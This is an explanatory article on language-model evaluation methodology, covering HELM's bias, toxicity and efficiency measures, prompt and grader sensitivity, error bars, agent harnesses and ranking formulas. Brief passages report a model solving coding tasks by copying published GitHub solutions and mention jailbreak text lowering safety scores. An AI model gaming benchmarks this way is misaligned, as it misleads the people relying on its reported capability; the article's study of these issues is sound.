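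*PakBBQ* (2025), an adaptation of the test for Pakistan, gives the formulas. The basic score is 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1. It runs from −1, when every such answer goes against the stereotype, to 1, when every one fits it. For ambiguous questions, the evaluator multiplies this score by 1 minus the accuracy. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 90 of 100 ambiguous questions, gives the stereotyped answer to eight and the opposite answer to two. The basic score is 0.6, and the final score is 0.6 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.06.

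In HELM's 2022 results, text-davinci-002 got 89.5% of BBQ right, T0++ 48.4%, and TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, 44.9%. No other model got above 40%. On ambiguous questions, these three models were biased in line with the prejudices of wider society, while all the others were biased the opposite way.

Guessing would give about 33%, so most of the models probably understood too little of the questions for their answers to reveal any prejudice. Only three models scored clearly above that level, which is too few to conclude that better models are more prejudiced, but the finding is a reason to keep measuring bias as models improve.

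BBQ is still used to test current models, but its bias score needs to be read alongside accuracy on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) tests a method of training models to follow a written set of principles. When given harmful principles, the trained model had a bias score of −0.006 on ambiguous questions, which looks almost perfectly neutral, and got 98.2% of them right. It got only 10.8% of the unambiguous questions right, because it tended to answer "unknown" even when the passage contained the answer.

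### Toxicity

HELM measures toxicity by sending each completion to Perspective API, an online service built to help websites moderate comments, and calculating the share that score at least 0.5. According to *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), the classifier behind the service was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, and its score can be read as the probability that a text is toxic.

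Liang and colleagues knew that newer classifiers might be better, but they chose Perspective because other researchers had tested it so thoroughly that its faults were well known. Their own illustration may show one fault. It labels a model's output as toxic when the model continues a sentence about the father of Caspar Weinberger, an American politician, by writing that he was the "son of an immigrant grocer".

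In 2022 the models seldom produced text in ordinary tasks that Perspective classified as toxic. The rate was below 1% for every model on questions about Wikipedia articles, and it reached 2–3% for several models on questions about stories. But the rate depended heavily on the prompt. YaLM, a model from the Russian company Yandex, produced toxic text 15.7% of the time when HELM gave it the beginnings of toxic sentences, compared with 2.8% for milder beginnings. The low rates in the core scenarios are therefore partly due to the material, and they don't show how a model would respond to a user trying to provoke it.

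Perspective, the outside API that HELM uses to score toxicity, can also change without notice. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored HELM's stored completions with Perspective about six months after HELM's release. Of the 37 models HELM covered by then, 13 had different scores, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd. The researchers also rescored a standard set of prompts from 2020 and found that the number of toxic ones had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676.

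Pozzobon and colleagues recommended that HELM rescore a fixed set of texts with Perspective API whenever it added a model, and redo the old results if the scores had changed. This will be impossible after December 31, 2026, which Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service. HELM published all its completions, so researchers can still run them through another classifier, but they won't be able to score new models with Perspective API to compare them with the old ones.

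### Efficiency

HELM reports the energy used and carbon emitted in training. Where developers had published neither figure, the team estimated the energy by multiplying the number of processors by their power use and the hours of training, then adding 10% for cooling and other overheads. They multiplied this by the emissions per unit of electricity from the local supply to estimate the carbon. GPT-J, a small open model, trained for 35 days on 256 processor cores, which comes to about 33.5 megawatt-hours and 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The estimate for davinci, OpenAI's original GPT-3, is about 1,287 megawatt-hours and 552 tonnes.

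For everyday use, the question is how long a model takes to answer. Simply timing the replies would be misleading, because a slow one may only mean that the company's computers were busy. HELM therefore estimates two cleaner figures. The "denoised" time is how long the model takes on its owner's equipment without the delays from other traffic. The "idealized" time assumes that every model runs on the same hardware and software, which is a fairer comparison but requires knowledge of the model's design. Both use the same formula:

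Time = F(length of the prompt) + g × (number of output tokens)

F is the time needed to read the prompt, and g is the time needed to write one more token. In HELM's test of ranking search results, text-davinci-002 took 0.21 seconds per passage, so ranking 30 passages one after another would take over six seconds.

The formula holds for reasoning models, but the result now depends mostly on the number of output tokens. On the 300 prediction-market questions, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning wrote about 2 million tokens, or roughly 6,700 per question, while Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 138,000, or roughly 460 per question. Comparing the models' time per token would miss most of this difference, so evaluators need to report the total time or cost per question.

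### What the other six measures add to accuracy

In 2022, Liang and colleagues found that models that did well on one of accuracy, robustness and fairness nearly always did well on the other two, across all the scenarios. If so, it may not be worth paying for thousands of extra queries with typos in them to test robustness.

The objection is partly valid for these two measures. HELM measures robustness and fairness as accuracy on slightly altered questions, with the original question included, so both were almost certain to correlate with accuracy. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation depends partly on how they chose to measure. They were more surprised by the fairness result, because several earlier studies had found a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, though with different definitions and other kinds of model.

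But a correlation across 30 models can hide a large drop in accuracy for one of them. TNLG v2 was the third most accurate model on NarrativeQA, which tests question answering about stories, but its accuracy fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the inputs were altered. On a set of practical classification tasks, text-davinci-002 fell from 66.7% to 40.0% under the fairness alterations.

The models also ranged in size from 350 million to 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Over such a range, a strong correlation between two measures mostly shows that weak models score poorly on both. People choosing a model usually compare a few good ones, and the ranking of those models can differ from one measure to another. On the common-sense test HellaSwag, for example, Cohere's largest model was slightly more accurate than TNLG v2 (81.1% to 79.9%) but fell behind after the fairness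 alterations (66% to 67.8%).

The other four measures didn't track accuracy consistently. On HellaSwag, more accurate models were worse calibrated, with a correlation above 0.85 between accuracy and calibration error, whereas on OpenBookQA, another commonsense test, they were better calibrated, and the relationship was almost as strong. Accuracy remains an unreliable guide to calibration in better models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that the two tended to rise together, but far from perfectly, and that none of the models it tested was well calibrated.

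Toxicity had almost no correlation with the other measures, largely because it was close to zero everywhere. Efficiency correlated only weakly with them, although within a family of models the larger versions were more accurate and cost more to run. Models that scored better on fairness tended to score worse on gender bias, with an average correlation above 0.5. That last result should be treated with some caution, because the bias score depends heavily on which words a model happens to use. Still, T0++ was the most toxic model in head-to-head comparisons and one of the three least gender-biased, so a developer who checked only one of these measures would have misjudged it.

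Measuring robustness and fairness added very little to HELM's ranking of 30 models, but the 38.9% result would matter to a company planning to use TNLG v2 to answer questions that customers type in a hurry.

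## How prompts, answer formats, graders and sample size change a score

Each item in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, consists of the start of a passage and four possible endings. Liang and colleagues tested Meta's OPT on these items in three ways. OPT scored 79.1% when they gave each ending its own prompt and took the one to which OPT assigned the highest probability as its answer. It scored 30.2% when they showed all four endings together and had it choose a letter, where guessing would give 25%. It scored 54.8% when they used separate prompts but adjusted each probability for how likely the ending was without the passage, so that common phrases had no advantage.

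The model, the questions and the answer key were the same each time, so the score depends on the test procedure as well as on OPT. Separate prompts suit HellaSwag because choosing an ending is close to predicting how a text continues, which is what a language model does. On OpenBookQA, the best method depended on the model.

| | Separate prompts, adjusted | Separate prompts | Choices together |
|---|---|---|---|
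| OPT | 58.6% | 44.6% | 30.9% |
| Anthropic's model | 55.8% | 44.4% | 69.6% |

OPT is slightly ahead of Anthropic's model, level with it, or almost 39 points behind it, depending on the method. If each model gets its own best method, Anthropic's leads by 11 points. The other four models in this experiment followed OPT's pattern. Anthropic had trained its model with human feedback, which probably helped it with questions laid out like an exam paper.

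### Three versions of MMLU

Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the AI company Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how Hugging Face ran the same questions through three programs: one from MMLU's makers, one from HELM, and the one the leaderboard used, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI.

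The prompts differed a little. EleutherAI's, for example, left out the line naming the subject. The scores depended more on how each program decided which answer the model had chosen.

| | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the program compares | The probabilities of the letters A to D | The letter that the model writes | The probabilities of the whole answers, letter and text |
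| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The original and HELM programs can score the same answer differently when the model's most likely next word isn't one of the four answer letters. In Hugging Face's example, that word is "Zygote". The original program compares only the four letters and marks the answer correct if the right one is the most likely, while HELM's program marks it wrong. Such cases are rare because the prompt includes five solved examples, and the difference hardly affected LLaMA-65B's score.

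Comparing whole answers changed the results much more. Falcon-40B moved from third place to first, and GPT-NeoX-20B, which had scored close to chance, gained seven points. EleutherAI's program had scored LLaMA-65B so far below its published result that someone testing a perfect copy of the model would have thought the training had gone badly wrong. EleutherAI's contributors later changed the program to work like the original.

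### Wording and layout

Small changes to the prompt can have effects just as large. Liang and colleagues found that Anthropic's model scored 67.3% on questions about Wikipedia passages with one prompt format, but the same format cut the score of BLOOM, an open model, from around 60% to 8.5%. On all four scenarios they tried, GLM did best when the prompt began by calling it an expert AI assistant.

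The choice of solved examples usually mattered less. For 24 of 28 models, the typical gap between the best and worst results across three random sets of examples was under three points. But on those same Wikipedia questions, OpenAI's davinci had F1 scores of 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with the three sets.

Later experiments found that scores were even more sensitive to the prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which scores differed by up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning, and paraphrasing the instructions changed the ranking of models. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between the solved examples could shift accuracy by 30 points.

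It would be natural to conclude that language models are hopelessly erratic. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the trouble lies in the marking. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Google's Gemma-2 scored anywhere from 25% to 90% when a program compared the probabilities of the options. When Gemma-2 wrote out its answer and a second model checked it against the key, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. (The paper also gives the remaining range as 17 points, which is impossible with that standard deviation and 12 templates. It was probably 1.7.)

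For the four open models, the average correlation between rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a set of maths problems, a marking program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the model judge's. So the improvement seems to come from tolerant marking, which doesn't always require a second model.

Wording still had some effect. When people checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 graduate-level science questions, only 52% of the questions had the same verdict under all 12 templates. The gains and losses largely cancelled out in the total, so wording matters less for comparing averages than for a user asking a single question.

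### People and models as graders

Exact match and F1 compare only the wording of answers. People can judge meaning, but human grading is slow and expensive. Liang and colleagues had no established automatic test for disinformation, so they paid crowdworkers to judge, for example, how well a generated headline supported a given belief, on a five-point scale from "strongly support" to "contradict". They could afford this for only six of their 30 models.

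Many evaluators now use a language model as the judge. It may check an answer against a key, score it against a rubric, or pick the better of two answers. It often agrees well with human graders, but its errors tend to be systematic.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model judge with human raters on legal questions answered by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The judge and the raters agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge rejected 10.8% that the raters accepted, often because the answer was correct but lacked detail, and accepted 0.9% that the raters rejected. GPT-4o therefore scored 62.1% with the judge but would have scored 72.0% with the raters.

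Evaluators can correct for this if they know both error rates. Suppose a model's true accuracy is θ, the judge accepts a share q₁ of right answers, and it rejects a share q₀ of wrong ones. The observed score is then

Observed = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) takes the case of a judge that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. A model that is right 20% of the time would score 42%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%. The judge flatters weak models, marks down strong ones, and shrinks a real gap of 70 points to 42. Solving the equation for θ removes the bias:

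θ = (Observed + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

People have to mark a sample of the answers to estimate the two error rates, and the rates may not hold for other material. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, the judge's marks were on average almost identical to those of human reviewers, with a correlation of 0.76 across individual solutions. But the judge met a formal standard for replacing an expert only on solutions written by people, not on those written by language models, which are the ones the judge would mark in a benchmark.

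When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect which one it picks. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order reversed a small judge's verdict 32.0% of the time and stronger judges' verdicts 11.7–14.7% of the time. Repeating a comparison in the same order won't reveal this bias, since a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that high consistency often hid severe position bias. It also found that some judges moved by as many as 14 places out of 21 from one benchmark to another, so a judge that does well on one kind of material may do badly on another.

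Evidence is mixed on whether judges still favour long answers. *Reliability without Validity* measured a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges, whereas *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* added meaningless padding to answers and found a bias of about 0.13 even for its stronger judges. The two studies probably measured the bias differently.

Using a panel of judges has limited benefit because its members tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier work on more than 350 models, which found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

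### Wrong answer keys

Even a perfect grader will mark some answers incorrectly if the answer key contains errors. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) reports that Gema and colleagues had 14 experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated that 6.49% contained errors, rising to 57% in one subject. If each of these errors causes a correct answer to be marked wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 93.5%. A model can score higher only by giving the same wrong answers as the key.

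Such mistakes also spread, because the makers of new benchmarks copy items from old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used patterns in many models' results to flag suspicious items. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong key or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the rest. One model agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, against 38% for similar models, so its developers may have trained it on the benchmark or tuned it too closely.

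Errors that affect all models equally change the scores but not the ranking. *BigO(Bench)* reports that stricter tests cut scores on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, by up to 19.3–28.9% but barely changed the order of the models. But *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected the answer keys for a set of database queries and found only a weak correlation between the old and new rankings.

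Coding benchmarks for agents grade with hidden tests instead of an answer key, and these tests can also be wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to the SWE-bench Verified set that OpenAI has abandoned, and repaired or removed 480 of them. One task told the model to use a folder's name when an application's name was unreadable. The models did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No system had ever passed this task, but all five that the engineers tried passed once the missing instruction was added. Other tests were too lenient, such as those for a task that asked for a cache, which would have passed code that never stored anything.

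### Error bars

Even with a flawless procedure, some of a score is luck in the choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a much larger set that the benchmark's makers could have used. If a model gets a share p of n items right, the standard error (roughly, the typical size of the sampling error) is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that scores 70% on 1,000 items, this is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 0.0145, or 1.45 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is about ±2.8 points. For the difference between two such models, the squares of the standard errors add up:

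SE of the difference = √(1.45² + 1.45²) = 2.05 points

The interval is now about ±4 points, so a lead of three points could easily be luck.

That calculation is right when the two models answered different questions. If they answered the same ones, a hard batch will have hurt both, and much of the luck cancels out. The formula becomes

Paired SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' marks on the individual items. If r is 0.5, the paired standard error is 1.45 points and the interval shrinks to ±2.8, so the three-point lead is now just statistically significant. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to that of a single model, which is what an r of 0.5 implies. The calculation costs nothing, but it requires the results for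 each item, and most leaderboards only show totals.

Related items have the opposite effect. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller found that the simple formula greatly understated the standard error, which rose from 0.44 to 1.34 after allowing for this grouping. The 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones.

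A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, and evaluators can reduce this noise by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. Wang found that in paired comparisons this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging helps a lot. On HumanEval, which has 164 items, an unpaired comparison can distinguish two models scoring around 50% only if they differ by at least 11 points. Pairing lowers this threshold to eight points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between two and four. Miller advises against reducing the noise by making the model less random, because that changes the model's behavior and can make the score less certain.

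The simple formula is also unreliable on small benchmarks. If a model gets 20 out of 20 items right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model were certain to always succeed. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 items. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, among others. For 20 out of 20, it runs from about 84% to 100%.

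These intervals don't account for differences in evaluation procedure. OPT's highest and lowest HellaSwag scores, which come from different procedures, are 49 points apart, even though each would have a margin of error of less than three points with 1,000 items.

### Reasoning effort, tools and agent software

Evaluators of current models worry more about how long the model may reason, which tools it may use and what software runs it than about whether the answer choices appear together. That software, often called a scaffold or harness, passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and controls when the run ends.

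The report on *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives results for one version of the model at different reasoning-effort settings. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard maths problems, accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6% as effort increased. Accuracy hardly changed on tests where the model already did very well. On coding tasks, more effort made the model write more but was only weakly related to accuracy.

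Tools can matter as much. When Dan and colleagues let a leading model use the internet, it solved 351 tasks by copying the published solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub. After they blocked the site, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

The evidence on how agent software affects scores is less consistent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5 scores on the original SWE-Bench Pro of 45.9% with the standard software and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. On the repaired version, Dan and colleagues ran three open models in three agent programs each. The gap between a model's best and worst scores was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. But these models solved most of the tasks, which leaves little room for differences. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 with one program and 32 with another. Kimi K3 scored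 1.5 points higher in one program than in another but used twice as many tokens per solved task.

Better models may depend less on their software. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives a range of 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one coding benchmark, but only 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted the same pattern but didn't find it when he tested five models on research and file-handling tasks. On the harder tasks, the choice of software changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 14 points. When he excluded runs affected by a technical fault, the gap was 28 points, the largest of any model. The size of the gap is uncertain because one of the three programs also had different tools, and he had switched off reasoning for all the models.

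Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculated the reliability of such leaderboards on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of particular combinations of model and agent program had a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994. When the same results were used to rank the models themselves, regardless of agent program, the reliability was only 0.148 to 0.841. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097, because the uncertainty comes from testing so few agent programs, often only two.

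### The same conditions or the best conditions

One remedy is to test every model in the same way, as HELM did. The OpenBookQA results show that identical conditions can still favor one model, and Liang and colleagues, who created HELM, questioned in what sense uniform testing is fair.

The alternative is to give each model the conditions that suit it best. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tried five kinds of prompt on six models and seven benchmarks, starting from HELM's usual one. With the best prompt for each model, scores rose by 6% on average and the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On a test of medical calculations, OpenAI's o3 Mini had led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0%, but with the best prompts Claude led by 35.3% to 34.7%.

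Telling the models to reason step by step raised the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%, and automatic searches for better prompts added only another 0.1 percentage points. o3 Mini gained little, probably because it reasons without being told to. So HELM's single prompt had put the other models at a disadvantage, and one better prompt for all models would have removed most of it.

Choosing the best conditions can inflate a score, because the highest of five noisy scores is likely to be partly due to luck. Many of the scores in this study had margins of error of around three points, wider than the final gap between Claude and o3 Mini. The evaluator may also try harder with some models than with others. Starace notes that in one study the research group METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting the agent software for two models, and less on the rest.

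A fair compromise is to search for good settings for every model in the same way, with the same budget, on practice questions that aren't in the test. The better remedy also depends on what the score is for. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method works should hold everything else constant. A company buying a coding assistant should test the whole product, including the software it comes with. A developer who wants to show that a model can't do something dangerous has to look for the conditions in which the model performs best, because a capable model can score 8.5% with the wrong prompt.

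## How scores are combined into rankings

HELM's 2022 results form one large table for each quality it measured, with models as rows and scenarios as columns. A model with the best score in every column would clearly rank first, but most models lead in some columns and trail in others. Ranking them therefore requires deciding how much a lead in summarising news is worth against a deficit in answering science questions, and a publisher and a school might reasonably decide differently.

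Leaderboards usually leave the choice of how to combine scores implicit in a formula. Some average the scores, some count how often each model beats the others, and some ask people to vote for the better of two answers and calculate ratings from the votes.

### Counting wins

HELM counted wins, separately for each measure. A model's mean win rate is the share of the other models that it beats, averaged over scenarios:

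Mean win rate = (1/S) Σₛ (models beaten on scenario s) / (M − 1)

Here S is the number of scenarios and M the number of models. Counting wins avoids having to convert between metrics. Adding an F1 of 0.6 to a ROUGE score of 0.15 makes little sense, but either metric can be used to determine whether one model beat another. However, a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of thirty points.

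The mean win rate also depends on which other models are in the table, so two models can swap places even though their scores haven't changed. Suppose A narrowly beats B on two scenarios and B clearly beats A on a third. Someone then adds two weaker models, C and D.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Mean score | Win rate, A and B only | Win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
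| A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B | 78 | 69 | 75 | 74.0 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 65 | 58.3 | – | 0.33 |
| D | 55 | 45 | 70 | 56.7 | – | 0.22 |

At first A leads by 0.67 to 0.33. With C and D added, A still beats every rival on scenarios 1 and 2 and none on scenario 3, so its score stays at 0.67. B now beats two of its three rivals on scenarios 1 and 2 and all three on scenario 3, so its score rises to (2/3 + 2/3 + 1)/3 = 0.78. Adding only one such model would have produced a tie, and adding ten would have put B ahead by 0.94 to 0.67.

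Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, found the same thing in HELM's real results. The top two models, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Cohere's XXL, swapped places depending on whether the table included Cohere Medium, a weaker model. Perlitz and colleagues expect this to be common, because companies tend to release a model in several sizes. The smaller versions have much the same strengths as the largest but are a little worse at everything, so the largest beats them on every scenario, while its rivals beat them only on some.

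A company could exploit this by submitting many copies of its own model, each with one deliberate mistake per scenario. Perlitz and colleagues don't expect anyone to do so, but they'd prefer a benchmark on which a model can rise only by getting better results. A simpler way to raise a model's average is to leave out a bad result. A model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three scenarios averages 0.6, below a rival with 0.8 on all three. If its developer doesn't report the third result, the model averages 0.9 and overtakes the rival.

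A better way of counting wins wouldn't fully solve the problem. Perlitz and colleagues point out that the mean win rate is a variant of the Borda count, a voting method in which a candidate gets a point for each rival placed below it on a ballot. Here the scenarios are the voters and the models are the candidates. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no method that uses only the voters' rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that the order of two candidates shouldn't depend on a third. Averaging the scores avoids this problem because it uses the size of each lead, but it requires a one-point lead to mean the same thing on every scenario.

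### How stable HELM's ranking was

Perlitz and colleagues also tested how much HELM's ranking depended on its design choices. To test the choice of scenarios, they drew 16 at random from HELM's 16, allowing repeats, so that some scenarios counted more than once and others dropped out. They did this 1,000 times, each time recalculating the ranking and measuring how well it agreed with the original. Their measure, Decision Impact on Reliability (DIoR), is the lower end of the 95% interval for that agreement, so a value near 1 means that the choice hardly affects the ranking.

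HELM's ranking depended heavily on the choice of scenarios, and a different, equally reasonable set would quite likely have produced a different winner. The choice of items within each scenario mattered much less, and a tenth of the items gave nearly the same overall order. But even with all the items, neighbouring models often swapped places when the researchers redrew the sample. Perlitz and colleagues conclude that it is "pointless" to discuss which model came first. For models two places apart, a quarter of the computation was enough to bring the average error rate below 5%.

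This method treats the 16 scenarios as a random draw from a larger pool, which Perlitz and colleagues acknowledge is an assumption. The HELM team chose them to cover a list of tasks, so the choice of scenarios is less of a concern for someone who cares about exactly those tasks. But the team often picked datasets for practical reasons, and another team could easily have chosen different ones.

HELM also grouped 40 smaller datasets into its 16 scenarios, so that no skill would count too heavily just because it had several datasets. The grouping can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model wins on datasets 1 and 2 and another wins on 3 and 4. If the first two datasets form one scenario and the others stand alone, the first model loses by two scenarios to one. Perlitz and colleagues found that datasets in the same scenario didn't rank the models any more alike than datasets from different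 scenarios, so HELM gained little from grouping them. Counting every dataset separately cut the error rate for the top pairs of models from 22% to 14%.

The researchers used these findings to design Flash-HELM, a version that needs less computation and uses most of it on the best models. It first tests a new model on a small sample of items and gives it a provisional rank. Suppose the sample can place a model to within six ranks and the new model comes 30th. Its true rank is then unlikely to be better than 24th, and the test stops because few people care whether a model is 24th or 30th. A model that might belong higher moves on to a larger sample, in steps of 20, 50, 200 and 1,000 items, and a contender for first place gets the full test. On seven models not used in the analysis, Flash-HELM came close to the full ranking while cutting computation by a factor of up to 200. HELM's software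 later included the method.

### From win rates to averages

HELM's makers released a smaller benchmark, *HELM Lite*, in December 2023. Liang, Mai and colleagues note there that a model's mean win rate can't be interpreted without knowing which other models were in the comparison. They kept the measure anyway because they thought it dubious to average metrics that measure different things.

By March 2025, the project had switched from mean win rate to mean score for ranking models in HELM Capabilities, a test of five general abilities. Stanford CRFM says it made the change because the mean win rate depends on which models are compared, and because tiny differences in a scenario's scores can reverse ranks. To average the scores, the team rescaled a dialogue score from a 1-to-10 range to the 0-to-1 range of the others.

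The choice of formula still matters, as HELM Long Context shows. This September 2025 leaderboard tests how well models handle very long inputs, such as whole novels. Stanford CRFM published scores for 11 models on five tasks and ranked the models by mean score. The last column below applies the old formula to the same scores.

| | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 0.92 |
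| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 0.68 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 0.70 |

GPT-4.1 is first either way, but Llama 4 Maverick moves from fifth place to second, and GPT-4.1 mini drops from second to joint fourth. GPT-4.1 mini's average is high partly because of a task that requires combining facts from several documents, on which scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.70. Maverick was third at summarising novels, but scores on that task ranged only from 0.110 to 0.176, so doing well there barely raised its average. The summaries therefore have only about a fifth as much influence on the ranking as the document task, even though the formula gives all five tasks equal weight.

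The win rate has the opposite fault, because it counts even a tiny lead as a full win. On a task of finding the right passage in a long conversation, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Maverick by 0.216 to 0.215, and Maverick beat GPT-4.1, which scored 0.214.

Neither order of the four runners-up is very reliable. Each task had only 100 items, so the mean score has a standard error of roughly 0.015, and the four models are within 0.011 of each other.

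Rescaling can make scores easier to average. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* describes how the Open LLM Leaderboard subtracts the score expected from random guessing and stretches the rest to run from 0 to 100. A model that gets 70% on a test with four options then scores (70 − 25)/75 = 60%, while 70% on a yes/no test becomes (70 − 50)/50 = 40%. Even after rescaling, a point on one test may be harder to earn or more useful than a point on another.

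A single scenario can also decide which model has the highest average. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked first on HELM Capabilities with 0.679, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674, mainly because of its score on a set of olympiad-style maths problems. Claude led two of the other four scenarios, and two other models led one each. The separate scenario scores would be more useful to someone with no interest in olympiad maths.

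For safety there's a stronger objection to averaging, because someone trying to misuse a model needs only one weakness. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) averages scores from five benchmarks, with higher scores for safer behaviour. One of them, HarmBench, consists of harmful requests. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.913 on the plain version and GPT-4o mini scored 0.849. When the requests included text designed to break through a model's safeguards, the order reversed, with Haiku falling to 0.625 and GPT-4o mini to 0.765. Kaiyom and colleagues warn that their results can't certify any model as safe, and that even the best models are very likely to behave unsafely at times.

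### What happened to the seven measures

HELM Lite, released a year after the original, measured only capabilities. Liang, Mai and colleagues dropped robustness and fairness because these had correlated closely with accuracy, and calibration because many newer models no longer exposed the probabilities needed to calculate it. They left safety to a separate benchmark.

| Leaderboard | Date | Benchmarks | Overall score | What counts towards it |
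|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite | December 2023 | 9 | Mean win rate | Accuracy, including translation quality |
| HELM Safety | November 2024 | 5 | Mean score | Accuracy on BBQ, the bias test; harmful answers and needless refusals |
| HELM Capabilities | March 2025 | 5 | Mean score | Accuracy, following instructions, quality of dialogue |
| HELM Long Context | September 2025 | 5 | Mean score | Accuracy, overlap with reference summaries |
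| HELM Arabic | December 2025 | 7 | Mean score | Accuracy, quality of written answers, a regional safety test |

Accuracy is the only measure that appears throughout. HELM Safety still tests for bias, using BBQ, but it has replaced the toxicity classifier with two language models that grade answers for harmfulness. None of these overall scores includes calibration, robustness, fairness or efficiency. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* still lists efficiency, bias and toxicity as things its software can measure, so the change is in what the project chose to show on its front pages. HELM also maintained leaderboards for fields such as medicine and finance, according to a copy of its project description on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software.

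There were good reasons for each cut, and HELM Lite added tests of medicine, law and translation. But the later rankings use far fewer scenarios than the original 16, and Perlitz and colleagues advise against this kind of reduction. They found that a ranking's reliability drops sharply as scenarios are removed, and that removing items is much safer.

A leaderboard's entry rules also affect which model comes first. For HELM Arabic, Stanford CRFM switched off the "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering, and excluded any model whose thinking mode can't be switched off. This makes the comparison between the remaining models fairer, but the top model is only the best of those that can run without thinking mode. LLM-X came first overall and on six of the seven benchmarks. Its developer, Arabic.AI, produced the leaderboard together with Stanford. Stanford publishes every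 prompt and answer, so outsiders can check the result. The original version left out the passages that some questions referred to, and in June 2026 the team reported that correcting this had changed some scores slightly.

HELM had closed its leaderboards to new evaluations two days earlier, although volunteers still maintain the software. Outsiders can run the tests on newer models themselves, and mean scores make the results easy to compare because a model's mean doesn't change when other models join the table. New scores won't always be comparable, though, because two of the five scores in HELM Capabilities depend on three language models from 2024 acting as judges. When their owners retire those models, nobody will be able to grade a new model in the same way.

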